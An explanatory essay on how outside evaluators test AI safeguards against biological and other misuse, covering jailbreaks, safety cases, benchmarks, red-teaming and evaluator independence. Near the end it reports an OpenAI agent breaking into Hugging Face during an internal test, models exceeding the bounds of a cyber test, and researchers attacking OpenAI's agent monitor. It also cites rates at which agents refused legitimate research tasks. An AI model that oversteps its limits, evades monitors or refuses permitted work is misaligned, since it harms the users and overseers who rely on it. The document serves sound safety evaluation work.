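# How independent evaluators judge whether AI safeguards work

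## What safeguards do and why outsiders test them

An AI safeguard is a measure that stops users from getting harmful help or actions from an AI model. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build large language models, which can answer questions in ordinary language, write software and operate computers, and sell access to them over the internet. The same knowledge can make a model useful both to someone developing a vaccine and to someone who wants a biological weapon, and the companies want to help only the first. Evaluators are people and organizations outside the company that test its safeguards or review its evidence that they work.

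Safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's answers. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an August 2025 blog post from AI Lab Watch, points out that anyone who has the weights can easily disable the safeguards, whether the developer published the weights or someone stole them. Safeguard testing therefore mostly concerns models that people reach through the developer's own website or its API, which lets other software send requests to the model.

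### One request and the layers it meets

If a user wants a chatbot to explain how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, part of the protection comes before the first message. The developer may block users in countries under sanctions, close the accounts of people who have broken its rules, ask for proof of identity, or keep its least restricted version for customers it has vetted, such as researchers at known institutions. One model can have several deployment configurations, each with its own users, access rules and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an overview by the industry body to which leading developers belong, lists most of these controls and their weak points. For instance, people can use stolen identities to pass an identity check, and the check may shut out honest people who have good reasons to stay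 anonymous.

If the user has an account, the question goes to an input classifier, a smaller automated system that flags or blocks harmful requests. The classifier typically scores each message for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score at which to block. A stricter setting stops more attackers but also turns away legitimate scientists.

Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. In refusal training, the developer shows the model many examples of requests it should decline, then rewards the kinds of answer that human raters or other AI systems prefer. The Forum acknowledges that this training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place. Some developers try to remove the capability too, by taking dangerous material out of the training data or by making a trained model "unlearn" it. But much of biology has both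 good and bad uses, models can infer missing facts from related ones, and unlearning may be reversible with modest effort.

If the model starts to answer anyway, an output classifier checks the text and can stop it before it reaches the user. If that fails, software and staff can still search days or weeks of a user's logged conversations for a pattern that no single message reveals, and the developer can then suspend the account. Suspension comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, but it may prevent later ones. Reviewers must also distinguish an attacker from a virologist with unusual questions, without prying into everyone's conversations.

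Not all developers use every layer. When the Forum compiled its list in July 2025, only refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers appeared in the safety frameworks of all its member companies. Review of usage over time and gradual release appeared in some of them, and the Forum classed identity checks as experimental or proposed.

Developers use several layers of safeguards because each layer misses some harmful requests. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, calls this strategy defence in depth: if one safeguard fails, another may still work. How much it helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose each of three layers stops nine harmful requests in ten (invented figures). If the layers fail independently, one request in a thousand gets through all three. If whatever defeats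 the first layer also defeats the other two, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single layer.

An evaluator cannot tell which case applies from a diagram of the system. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) therefore recommends testing controls individually, to find the weak component, and together, to get a better picture of the deployed system. Testing them together can also expose failures that occur even when each control works properly alone.

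The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts the layers in a way that is handier for a tester. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides them into three groups:

- Access safeguards keep a dangerous user away from the system altogether. Identity checks, account bans and restricted tiers belong here.
- System safeguards assume that the user has got in, and prevent harmful behaviour from reaching them. These are the refusal training and the classifiers.
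- Maintenance safeguards keep the other two groups effective as attackers learn.

Log review belongs to both the access and maintenance groups, since the same discovery can lead to a ban (access) and a repaired classifier (maintenance). AISI leaves out security against theft of the model, which is a separate field. Maintenance safeguards are easy to overlook because the user in the example never encounters them, but without them a good test result applies only to the week of the test.

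A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide class of them. The difference matters because a harmful project seldom depends on one answer. Someone trying to build a weapon with a model's help would have many questions, a lot of them unforeseeable, and with narrow jailbreaks they would have to start over for each new one, whereas a universal jailbreak would keep working. Narrow and universal are the ends of a scale, so a report that a model "was jailbroken" means little unless the tester also says how many kinds of request the method unlocked.

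### What can the model do, and who can get it to do so?

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, while a safeguard evaluation measures who can get the model to do it and how much effort that takes. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024) reports both kinds of test on the same group of models.

AISI measured the models' capability in chemistry and biology by asking them more than 600 privately written expert questions and comparing their answers with those of human specialists, who had web search and up to an hour for each question. The questions resembled ordinary scientific ones.

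To test the safeguards, it asked openly harmful questions, some from a public benchmark and some of its own. It asked them first plainly and then with an attack, and scored compliance both on a single try and on the best of five. It also measured accuracy on harmless questions about similar subjects before and after the attack, because a jailbreak that gets the model to comply but makes its answers wrong is worth much less to an attacker. It used one attack per model, tuned on a small set of questions and scored on others held back from the tuning, so that success would show the attack worked on a range of questions and not just through luck with a particular wording.

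Safeguards get in the way of capability tests because a refusal hides what the model can do. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists breaking safeguards as one way to bring out a model's full ability. A simpler way is to ask the developer for a version of the model without safeguards. Safeguard testers need this version too. If the guarded system gives a poor answer on some topic, only a comparison with the unguarded version can show whether the safeguards caused it or the model lacked the ability to answer well.

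In both kinds of test, a tester who does not try hard enough makes the system look safer than it is, by missing either an ability or a jailbreak. Safeguard testing has a further difficulty. Somebody with enough skill and time can probably get past the safeguards, so the developer needs to know whether the people it worries about can, and how much time and money it would take them (the evasion cost). In its 2024 exercise, AISI tested whether certain fairly basic attacks worked. One improvement it planned was a better measure of how plausible it is that users would find and use such attacks.

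Safeguard tests did not always matter much to release decisions. According to AI Lab Watch, a developer can show either that a system lacks dangerous capabilities or that it is safe despite having them. While the first argument holds, weak safeguards are little more than embarrassing, because a jailbreak unlocks nothing of consequence. Once the developer can no longer show that the system lacks dangerous capabilities, the case for release depends entirely on the second argument, so misjudging the safeguards means misjudging whether the release is safe.

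Developers can make the switch without proof that a model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues describe three developers that strengthened their protections in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that new models might help someone create a biological weapon. The switch may have come too late. AI Lab Watch argues that the developers had claimed, without showing it, that the preceding generation of models lacked dangerous capabilities.

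One company's safeguards may not stop a determined attacker, who can go elsewhere. Their value depends on the system's uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that it gives a user beyond the tools already available, including models whose weights anyone can download. AI Lab Watch makes this point, and partly for this reason considers misuse through a company's own service a smaller problem than stolen weights or models that pursue aims of their own. The Forum also concedes that one company's safeguards may become obsolete when others train equally capable models and release them without safeguards.

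The objection is right about old models but much weaker for new ones. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. During that time, the safeguards on the leading model restrict access to capabilities that nobody can get elsewhere. The safeguards therefore matter most just after release, when testers have had the least time with them.

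### Why outsiders, and which ones

Developers test their own safeguards and know their systems better than anyone, but they also want to release the product. In *Early lessons*, AISI gives this conflict of interest as one reason for outside testing. A third party without such a conflict can check the company's claims and decide independently which risks to examine. It may also find weaknesses that the developer missed, and a state body can bring knowledge about hostile actors that a company does not have. However, AISI considers the science too young for an evaluator to certify that a system is safe.

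The main evaluators are few:

- UK AISI has worked since November 2023, at first as the AI Safety Institute. It tests safeguards alongside misuse, autonomous behaviour and effects on society.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, it began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its 10 million dollars a year come to about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, by the account in N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*.
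- METR is a non-profit research group best known for measuring how long a task an AI system can complete on its own. AISI drew on its tasks for the 2024 tests.
- SecureBio is a biosecurity non-profit that helped to create the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard practical questions for virologists.
- Private firms sell red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the safeguards under agreed rules, and some build tests for governments. Scale AI developed a 600-question chemistry benchmark with the US center, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes.

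Developers also invite outside testing in other ways, such as through researcher access programmes and bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a working attack.

### From a first test to testing before release

AISI ran its first published safeguard tests in April 2024 and released the results the next month, shortly before an international AI summit in Seoul. The models were already on the market, and AISI identified them by colour instead of name. In August 2024, the US institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Developers still said at this stage that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, so no release depended on the results of a safeguard test.

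Between May and August 2025, four AI companies came to hold that their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons, and that safeguards would prevent it. According to AI Lab Watch's list, Anthropic was first, with Claude Opus 4 in May. OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Also in August, Google DeepMind followed with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and xAI said that Grok 4, on sale since July, needed safeguards too. Methods for checking such claims were only just appearing. UK AISI published its principles, with a five-step procedure, in 2025. It then published *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which presents an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that risk stays below a stated level.

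In 2026, testing before release became routine in the United States, at least formally. On May 5, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models, and that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

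President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Under the order, the framework cannot be read as a licensing requirement. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

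The order selects models by a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities, and its section on releasing models contains no instruction to test safeguards. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* says the US center does test safeguards, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. A government can therefore know a lot about what a new model can do while the public learns nothing about how well its safeguards work.

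In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested the safeguards of four widely used chatbots, an approach that didn't require the developers' consent. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) summarises their report, which became public on November 18.

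## Stating the claim and the evidence it needs

A test like the Government Accountability Office's can show that a chatbot gave a harmful answer. It can show that the safeguards failed only if someone said beforehand what they were supposed to prevent. "Our safeguards are strong" doesn't specify this, so the company could stand by that claim and reply that the answer was not very harmful, or that no ordinary user would have tried so hard.

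### From a usage rule to a requirement

UK AISI's five-step procedure therefore begins with a written safeguard requirement. AISI suggests adapting the rules that companies already publish for their users. The rule "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks" applies to users, so a user breaking it doesn't prove anything about the company. AISI rewrites the rule to say that safeguards must prevent users from being able to carry out such attacks. It also recommends naming the attackers the developer has in mind and any assumptions the developer makes.

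Even then "prevent" is too absolute to test, so the requirement has to state an evasion cost. Suppose a developer's rule is that nobody may use its model to develop biological weapons. A requirement that a tester could work with might read as follows (the numbers of hours and requests are invented):

> The attacker is a person working alone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They can search the internet, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks, but they don't have the model's weights or a vetted researcher's account. On the public chat service with all safeguards on, this person must need at least 200 hours of evasion work to get useful answers to 20 of the 100 requests on an expert list.

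The description of the attacker comes from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which calls such a person a novice. In that paper, graders score how useful each answer is from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model's answer. The requirement's assumptions determine which attacks count against it. Someone who steals the weights and switches off the safeguards does real damage, but doesn't show that the requirement was unmet. The first few words limit the requirement to one deployment configuration. A version for vetted virologists, which should answer some questions that the public version refuses, would need a separate requirement.

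A test can show that a claim written this way is false. If testers with a novice's resources get their 20 answers in 50 hours, the developer can strengthen the safeguards or weaken the requirement, and outsiders can see which it did.

In AISI's remaining steps, the developer first lists the safeguards it plans to use, though AISI accepts that not everyone involved needs to see commercially sensitive details. The developer then gathers evidence that the safeguards work, and third parties either collect some of this evidence or assess what the developer has collected. Next, the developer plans regular reassessments. Finally, it combines the evidence and the plan to justify its claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. AISI would like outsiders to criticise this justification and developers to publish it, with redactions where necessary.

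The order matters because a developer that writes its requirement after seeing the results can choose one that the results satisfy. But the five steps don't specify how much evidence is enough. In its later post on making evaluations actionable, AISI asks what to measure and what thresholds to set for a given level of risk, and offers the example safety case as one possible answer.

### The claim tree of the example safety case

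The hypothetical developer in the example has a model that, without safeguards, would give real help towards some large-scale harm. The developer therefore has to argue that the safeguards reduce the risk to the level of a less capable model.

Its top claim is that the assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold, which the developer might express in expected deaths per year or in financial damage. Three claims support this one. The first is that the only route to harm that matters is helping novices along one pathway. The second is that the risk along that pathway stays below the threshold if the developer keeps its safeguards and follows its procedures. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place. Most of the branches fall under the second claim. The table describes each branch in plain words and gives the support Clymer and colleagues offer for it.

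| Claim | Support offered | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| No other route to harm matters | Experts' reading of capability tests | Measurement and judgement |
| The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within a month | Its written procedures | Commitment |
| The list of harmful requests resembles what attackers would ask | Expert assessment | Judgement |
| The tested safeguards are a cautious stand-in for the deployed ones | A comparison of the two set-ups, and an expert view of how many answers a day a novice can use | Checkable fact and judgement |
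| The red team is more skilled than the novices and at least as well equipped | Hiring criteria, pay, access, no shares in the company | Mostly checkable facts |
| The model behaves in the test as it does in use | Arguments that tampering with its training data and deliberate deception are implausible | Judgement |
| The test allows for the time that account bans cost an attacker | A separate red team's results, with an expert adjustment for illegal methods | Measurement and judgement |
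| The risk model does not understate current risk | Expert assessment of its assumptions and inputs | Judgement |
| The risk model does not understate the risk in the month after a sudden collapse of the safeguards | A simulation, with expert assessment of its assumptions | Judgement |
| The estimated risk is below the threshold | The risk model's output | Calculation |
| The safeguards will stay in place | Written procedures, and a view that no outsider is likely to be able and willing to remove them | Commitment and judgement |

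The hours that the main red team needed, which most people would think of as the safeguard test, are used in this tree only in the calculation near the bottom. Those hours, the capability tests and the exercise on bans provide nearly all the measurements in the example. Most of the other branches concern whether those measurements can be trusted, and there the developer relies on experts. More testing would help only to a limited extent, because nobody can measure how well a list of requests matches plans that people have not made yet.

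Even the checkable facts can depend on a judgement. In deployment, the developer repairs known jailbreaks every 24 hours. In the test, it repairs them every 24 hours or after every three successful answers, whichever comes first, so it may repair them faster than it would in deployment. Clymer and colleagues call the change conservative because experts believe that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day. If the experts are wrong, and someone can usefully ask a month's worth of questions in an afternoon, the test overstates the protection. I think the right way to read such a tree is to look for the judgement that would reverse the conclusion if it were wrong.

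The branch on the model's behaviour has a different weakness, because it rests partly on two judgements about the models of early 2025 that may not hold for newer ones. The first is that models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, and the second is that the assistant could not cause large-scale harm on its own. A developer that reuses the argument has to defend both judgements again for each new model.

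Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and they don't claim the approach suits every threat. It works best for harmful projects that take weeks and many requests. If a few answers could enable the harm, or the harm could follow within days, a developer that needs a month to react would be too late. If there are many routes to harm, experts will struggle to write a representative list of requests. The developer could then test tasks for which help is especially easy to extract, since attackers who can't get that help probably can't get help with the rest.

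### What each kind of evidence can support

Fixed test sets are easy to run and repeat. For *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists with doctorates write 542 biology questions, each of which passed three rounds of expert review. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks and answer the other 144. Of the 398, 249 cover the most dangerous topics and 149 cover research with both good and bad uses. A verified researcher might properly ask those 149, so the correct response to them depends on the deployment configuration.

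Because the questions stay the same, an evaluator can compare different companies' models or successive versions of one model. The results support the claim that a model refuses direct questions on certain topics. They don't show what happens when a person keeps trying after a refusal, or whether the answers would have helped anyone in a laboratory.

Harmless questions matter as much as dangerous ones, because a model that refused every biology question would score perfectly on the dangerous ones. Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, gave AI agents 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional ones that concealed a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and supporting software, the agents refused from 7% to 74% of the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. With rates this varied,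 readers can't interpret how often a developer's system refuses dangerous tasks unless the developer also reports how often it refuses legitimate ones.

Automated attacks use software to generate and try many ways past the safeguards. An evaluator can rerun them after every update to check whether a repair has weakened something else. A successful automated attack refutes a claim of robustness just as a successful human attack would, but a failed one doesn't establish robustness, because people may think of approaches that the software doesn't try.

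Human red-teaming covers some of this. The Frontier Model Forum says it differs from benchmarks because experts interact back and forth with the model and because it is used to explore new risks. It also provides the most direct evidence for a requirement stated in hours of work, because evaluators can measure how much people of known skill obtain in a known time. The reliability of that measurement depends on test conditions such as the testers' pay, time and access.

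Bounties open the search to many more people and can continue after release. In Clymer and colleagues' example safety case, participants earn money only when they succeed, which gives them a reason to keep looking. But a month without reports is hard to interpret. Nobody may have found a jailbreak, or someone may have found one and kept it or sold it elsewhere because the reward was too low. The developer in the example therefore also watches black markets and buys jailbreaks whose price falls to what a novice might pay. A high market price would be some evidence that jailbreaks are scarce.

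Component tests examine one safeguard at a time. *GuardSet-X* (2025), a benchmark for the classifiers that screen requests and answers, found that performance varied widely between categories of risk and that most classifiers remained vulnerable to deliberate attack. A classifier with a good average can therefore still do poorly on biology. The classifiers also tended to miss harmful content more than they flagged harmless content, and missing harmful content is the more worrying error if the next layer depends on them.

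Testing a part separately is sometimes more practical. A red team that keeps losing its accounts spends its time replacing them, so Clymer and colleagues let the testers keep working, tell them when the system would have banned them, and add the time they would have needed to get a replacement account, which a separate team works out. This approach relies on an assumption about how the parts combine, which a test of the whole system can check. SecureBio assesses versions as close as possible to the deployment configuration, including safeguards.

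Records of use, such as blocked requests and banned accounts, are the only evidence here about real attackers. They can show that people attempt a certain kind of misuse and that the safeguards caught some attempts, but not how many went unnoticed. If alerts fall by half, attackers may have given up or learned to avoid detection.

For the hypothetical requirement above, a developer would need human red-teaming to estimate the 200 hours and a component test to factor in bans. Bounties and usage records would help keep the estimate current. A high score on a fixed test set, however large, would not show that the requirement was met.

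### What companies accept as sufficient

Company safety frameworks, in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks, give more detail about when a model needs safeguards than about what those safeguards must achieve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the company's original approach as if-then commitments to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a capability threshold. Under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic could release a model if its capabilities were far enough below the threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place.

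The current policy relies more on written argument. According to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, version 3.0 introduced reports every three to six months on capabilities, threats and protections, with outside review in some circumstances. Anthropic explains that version 3.2, of April 2026, lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request such a review and approve the choice of reviewers. It also names two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. But *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that, unlike its predecessors, it does not specify in advance which test results would show that a model had crossed them.

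Anthropic has some reason for the change, since AI News reports that the company finds these thresholds increasingly hard to measure, particularly in biology. But the change leaves outsiders with less to check. A threshold's wording alone also does not establish whether a model has crossed it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes an acknowledgement that the threshold for novel weapons, taken "at face value", would already cover Claude Opus 4.7 and many other models, yet Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic judged the later Opus 4.8 not to have crossed it.

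OpenAI classifies GPT-5.5 as "High" in biological and chemical capability, so its case for release depends on safeguards. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and added safeguards as a precaution. Its formal argument for both models is still that they lack the dangerous capability, so evaluators cannot hold Google to a claim that the safeguards are sufficient.

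Some frameworks also make the required level depend on competitors, as shown by clauses that AI Lab Watch quoted in August 2025. OpenAI could lower its requirements if a rival released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI said so publicly, did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stayed more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause. An evaluator using such a framework should ask which level is in force on the day of the test.

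The published evidence was also uneven. AI Lab Watch judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence of robust safeguards, though not a full safety case. Google DeepMind's report did not even specify that its classifiers blocked harmful answers. xAI claimed that its model answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even with a jailbreak. AI Lab Watch found this claim dubious because the model answered direct questions about making a nerve agent.

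In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they published a score, the passages that supported it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so that others could check the result.

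Their model framework first sets the greatest risk the company will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard of protection that the company must meet once the danger passes a set level. This is close to what AISI calls a safeguard requirement, and few companies had anything like it. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate, and many of their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

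Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. Companies could improve their governance by copying each other, but none had much worth copying on thresholds. The combined best practices would have scored 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the area that covers thresholds.

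These scores describe what companies promise in their documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The graders acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involved subjective judgement. Anthropic's 34% also predates its 2026 rewrite. The wording still has legal consequences, because a promise to do something "as appropriate" is very hard to violate. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

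### A proposed common standard for biological misuse

A shared standard would let evaluators compare companies without first translating each company's vocabulary. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM*, had already proposed one for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. In 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, turned to the safeguards themselves. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations to developers:

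1. Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by category of biological risk, with the false-positive rate on harmless questions.
2. Report robustness in a standard form, including how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do.
3. Judge whether the safeguards are adequate for each major deployment configuration, instead of once per model.
4. Specify how the requirements tighten as a model's biological uplift grows within a single capability tier.
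5. Report how new findings lead to a fresh assessment and to changes in the safeguards.
6. Offer trusted access to vetted researchers as models become more useful to science.
7. Add other oversight wherever that access relaxes the restrictions on the model.

The third recommendation is to report results by configuration. Otherwise, a developer could test the best-protected version of a model and let readers assume that the result covers the version it sells through another company's platform. Reporting by configuration also allows for legitimate differences, since a system that relaxes its refusals for vetted scientists may be adequate if the developer checks identities carefully and monitors use.

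The argument for tightening requirements within a tier is that a developer may put several generations of models in the same tier. A newer model near the top can give an attacker more help than an older one near the bottom, so a safeguard that made misuse of the older model unattractive may not do the same for the newer one, even if it takes just as long to bypass.

GovAI acknowledges that existing evaluations concentrate on the model and its immediate protections and give little information about access controls or monitoring after release. It therefore sketches a wider framework, with questions for each part of the system, and suggests combining the answers into composite "safeguard levels". A level would indicate which attackers a deployment can withstand. For example, a service might be adequate against a lone novice but not against a well-funded group, a difference that a simple pass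 would not show. GovAI calls the framework preliminary, and the report has not been formally peer reviewed.

### The risk of building to the test

Developers may tailor their models to any fixed standard. A company can train its model to refuse the exact questions in a benchmark, which raises its score without making misuse much harder. This risk is greatest for GovAI's first recommendation, a shared benchmark, because it works only if many people use the same questions. Marshall and colleagues offer BioTIER to developers for testing before release, which helps an honest developer find gaps but also lets a less honest one train on the questions.

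Test designers have partial remedies. The BioTIER questions vary in tone, length and directness, so a model can't pass just by reacting to alarming words, and a model that refuses everything loses marks on the harmless questions. Scale Labs has published only 500 of the 1,010 adversarial prompts in *FORTRESS*, which covers national security and public safety. An evaluator with access to the rest could compare a model's scores on the two sets. A much better result on the public prompts would suggest that the developer had tuned the model to them.

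Red-team tests need a similar rule. In the example safety case, the developer does not train its safeguards on the red team's queries, except through the same repair process it runs for real users. Otherwise the safeguards might become good at stopping these testers while remaining weak against everyone else.

A standard can also specify the questions a developer must answer without specifying the attacks. If developers must report how long capable people needed to get past the safeguards, testers can change their methods every time and still report in the same units. Requiring particular safeguards would be riskier, because a mandatory list could keep developers investing in measures that attackers have already learned to defeat. The Frontier Model Forum declines to name an ideal combination of safeguards because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

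Without a standard, each company would choose its own tests and have the same incentive to pass them, and outsiders would find this harder to notice. The composite levels deserve more suspicion, because the result depends on how the evaluator combines the parts. If the level is an average, a developer can offset a failing classifier with excellent identity checks, but an attacker with a stolen identity would then face only the failing classifier. Publishing the component results beside the level would let readers find that weakness.

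## Independence, access and the right to publish

Outside evaluators can publish how each part of a safeguard system performed only if the developer lets them test those parts and doesn't control the write-up. Before they start, evaluators need to agree with the developer on what they may test and for how long, who pays, how they must handle secrets and what they may publish. Afterwards, they have little to bargain with except the threat of leaving. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, has a standard for such terms called AEF-1. SecureBio helped write it and follows it in its own assessments.

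### What each level of access lets an evaluator check

Claims about safeguards range from what one user can get out of a chatbot to how a company reacts to an alert. Each row of the table adds to the access in the rows above it.

| Access | Claims an evaluator can check | What the evaluator still can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether a person with given skill and time gets harmful answers today | Which layer stopped a request, or whether the model could have answered it |
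| Early access to the guarded model | The same claims, in time to change the release | Whether the developer changes the system afterwards |
| Unguarded model | How much ability the safeguards remove, and how much a jailbreak restores | Whether the safeguards cover every route to the model |
| Safeguard design and logs | How well each classifier works, which deployment configurations it covers, what happens to its alerts | Whether staff keep to the rules when that is costly |
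| Internal documents and staff | Whether the developer follows its procedures and has left out unfavourable evidence | Whatever the developer deliberately hides |

The Government Accountability Office needed access only to the public products for its test, so no developer could choose the questions or prepare for them. But testers who work this way may break the terms of service or lose their accounts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends legal safe harbours for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

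Early access is more useful the longer it lasts. In the scheme UK AISI described in its first years, a round of automated tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, while full expert red-teaming could take several weeks. One tester working eight-hour days would need five working weeks to complete the 200 hours in the hypothetical requirement for a novice attacker. SecureBio discloses which versions it tested and how long it had them, and it says in its public reports when it considers the access insufficient.

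Giving outside evaluators a model without safeguards is dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber test. It attributed the incidents to the test set-ups and controls combined with the growing abilities of recent models, and noted that some cyber tests deliberately lower safeguards. A developer that asks how an evaluator will contain the model may therefore be raising a real safety concern rather than stalling. SecureBio similarly reserves the right to decline a test if protections against its harmful use are inadequate.

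Testers who have access to a safeguard's design can look for cases it wasn't built to catch. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The two found several new vulnerabilities. That system monitors agents inside the company, but an evaluator would need the same kind of access to find gaps in how customers are monitored.

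Evaluators can learn how a developer reached its conclusions from its documents and staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines a chapter of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and a survey on how the company used its models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work. It tried to mark the conclusions that depended on non-public material, which helps readers see where they are taking METR's word. It acknowledged that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

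Even evaluators working on site may lack the time or people to use their access. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood investigated how OpenAI's agents, during an internal test, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave the investigators two days on site, then invited them back for a total of six. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) adds that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

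### Who pays, who decides and who may edit

According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator could meet that standard and still let the developer choose the questions or cut the findings, so judging independence requires several separate checks.

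Payment is the most visible threat to an evaluator's independence. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no money from others. It discloses which arrangement applies and never takes money that depends on the result. Even a fee that doesn't depend on the result can influence an evaluator that hopes for another contract. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

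An evaluator may also have other business with the developer. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture was already a business partner of Anthropic. The two companies announced their partnership, which includes a joint business group, in December 2025. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it could still lose business by writing a harsh report. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

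Control over an evaluation's scope can matter more than money. A developer with excellent defences against biological misuse but poor ones against cyber attacks could commission an honest test of only the biological defences. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that companies often define the scope themselves. Charnock and colleagues would instead have developers give evaluators whatever they ask for, unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse and tells them what it is.

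A developer's right to edit an evaluator's report deserves the most attention, because readers can't account for findings they don't know were removed. If they know that the developer paid the evaluator, they can at least treat its conclusions with more caution. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove poor results. SecureBio also states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. When it can disclose the results, it publishes its own report alongside the developer's, so readers don't have to rely on a sentence quoted in a company document.

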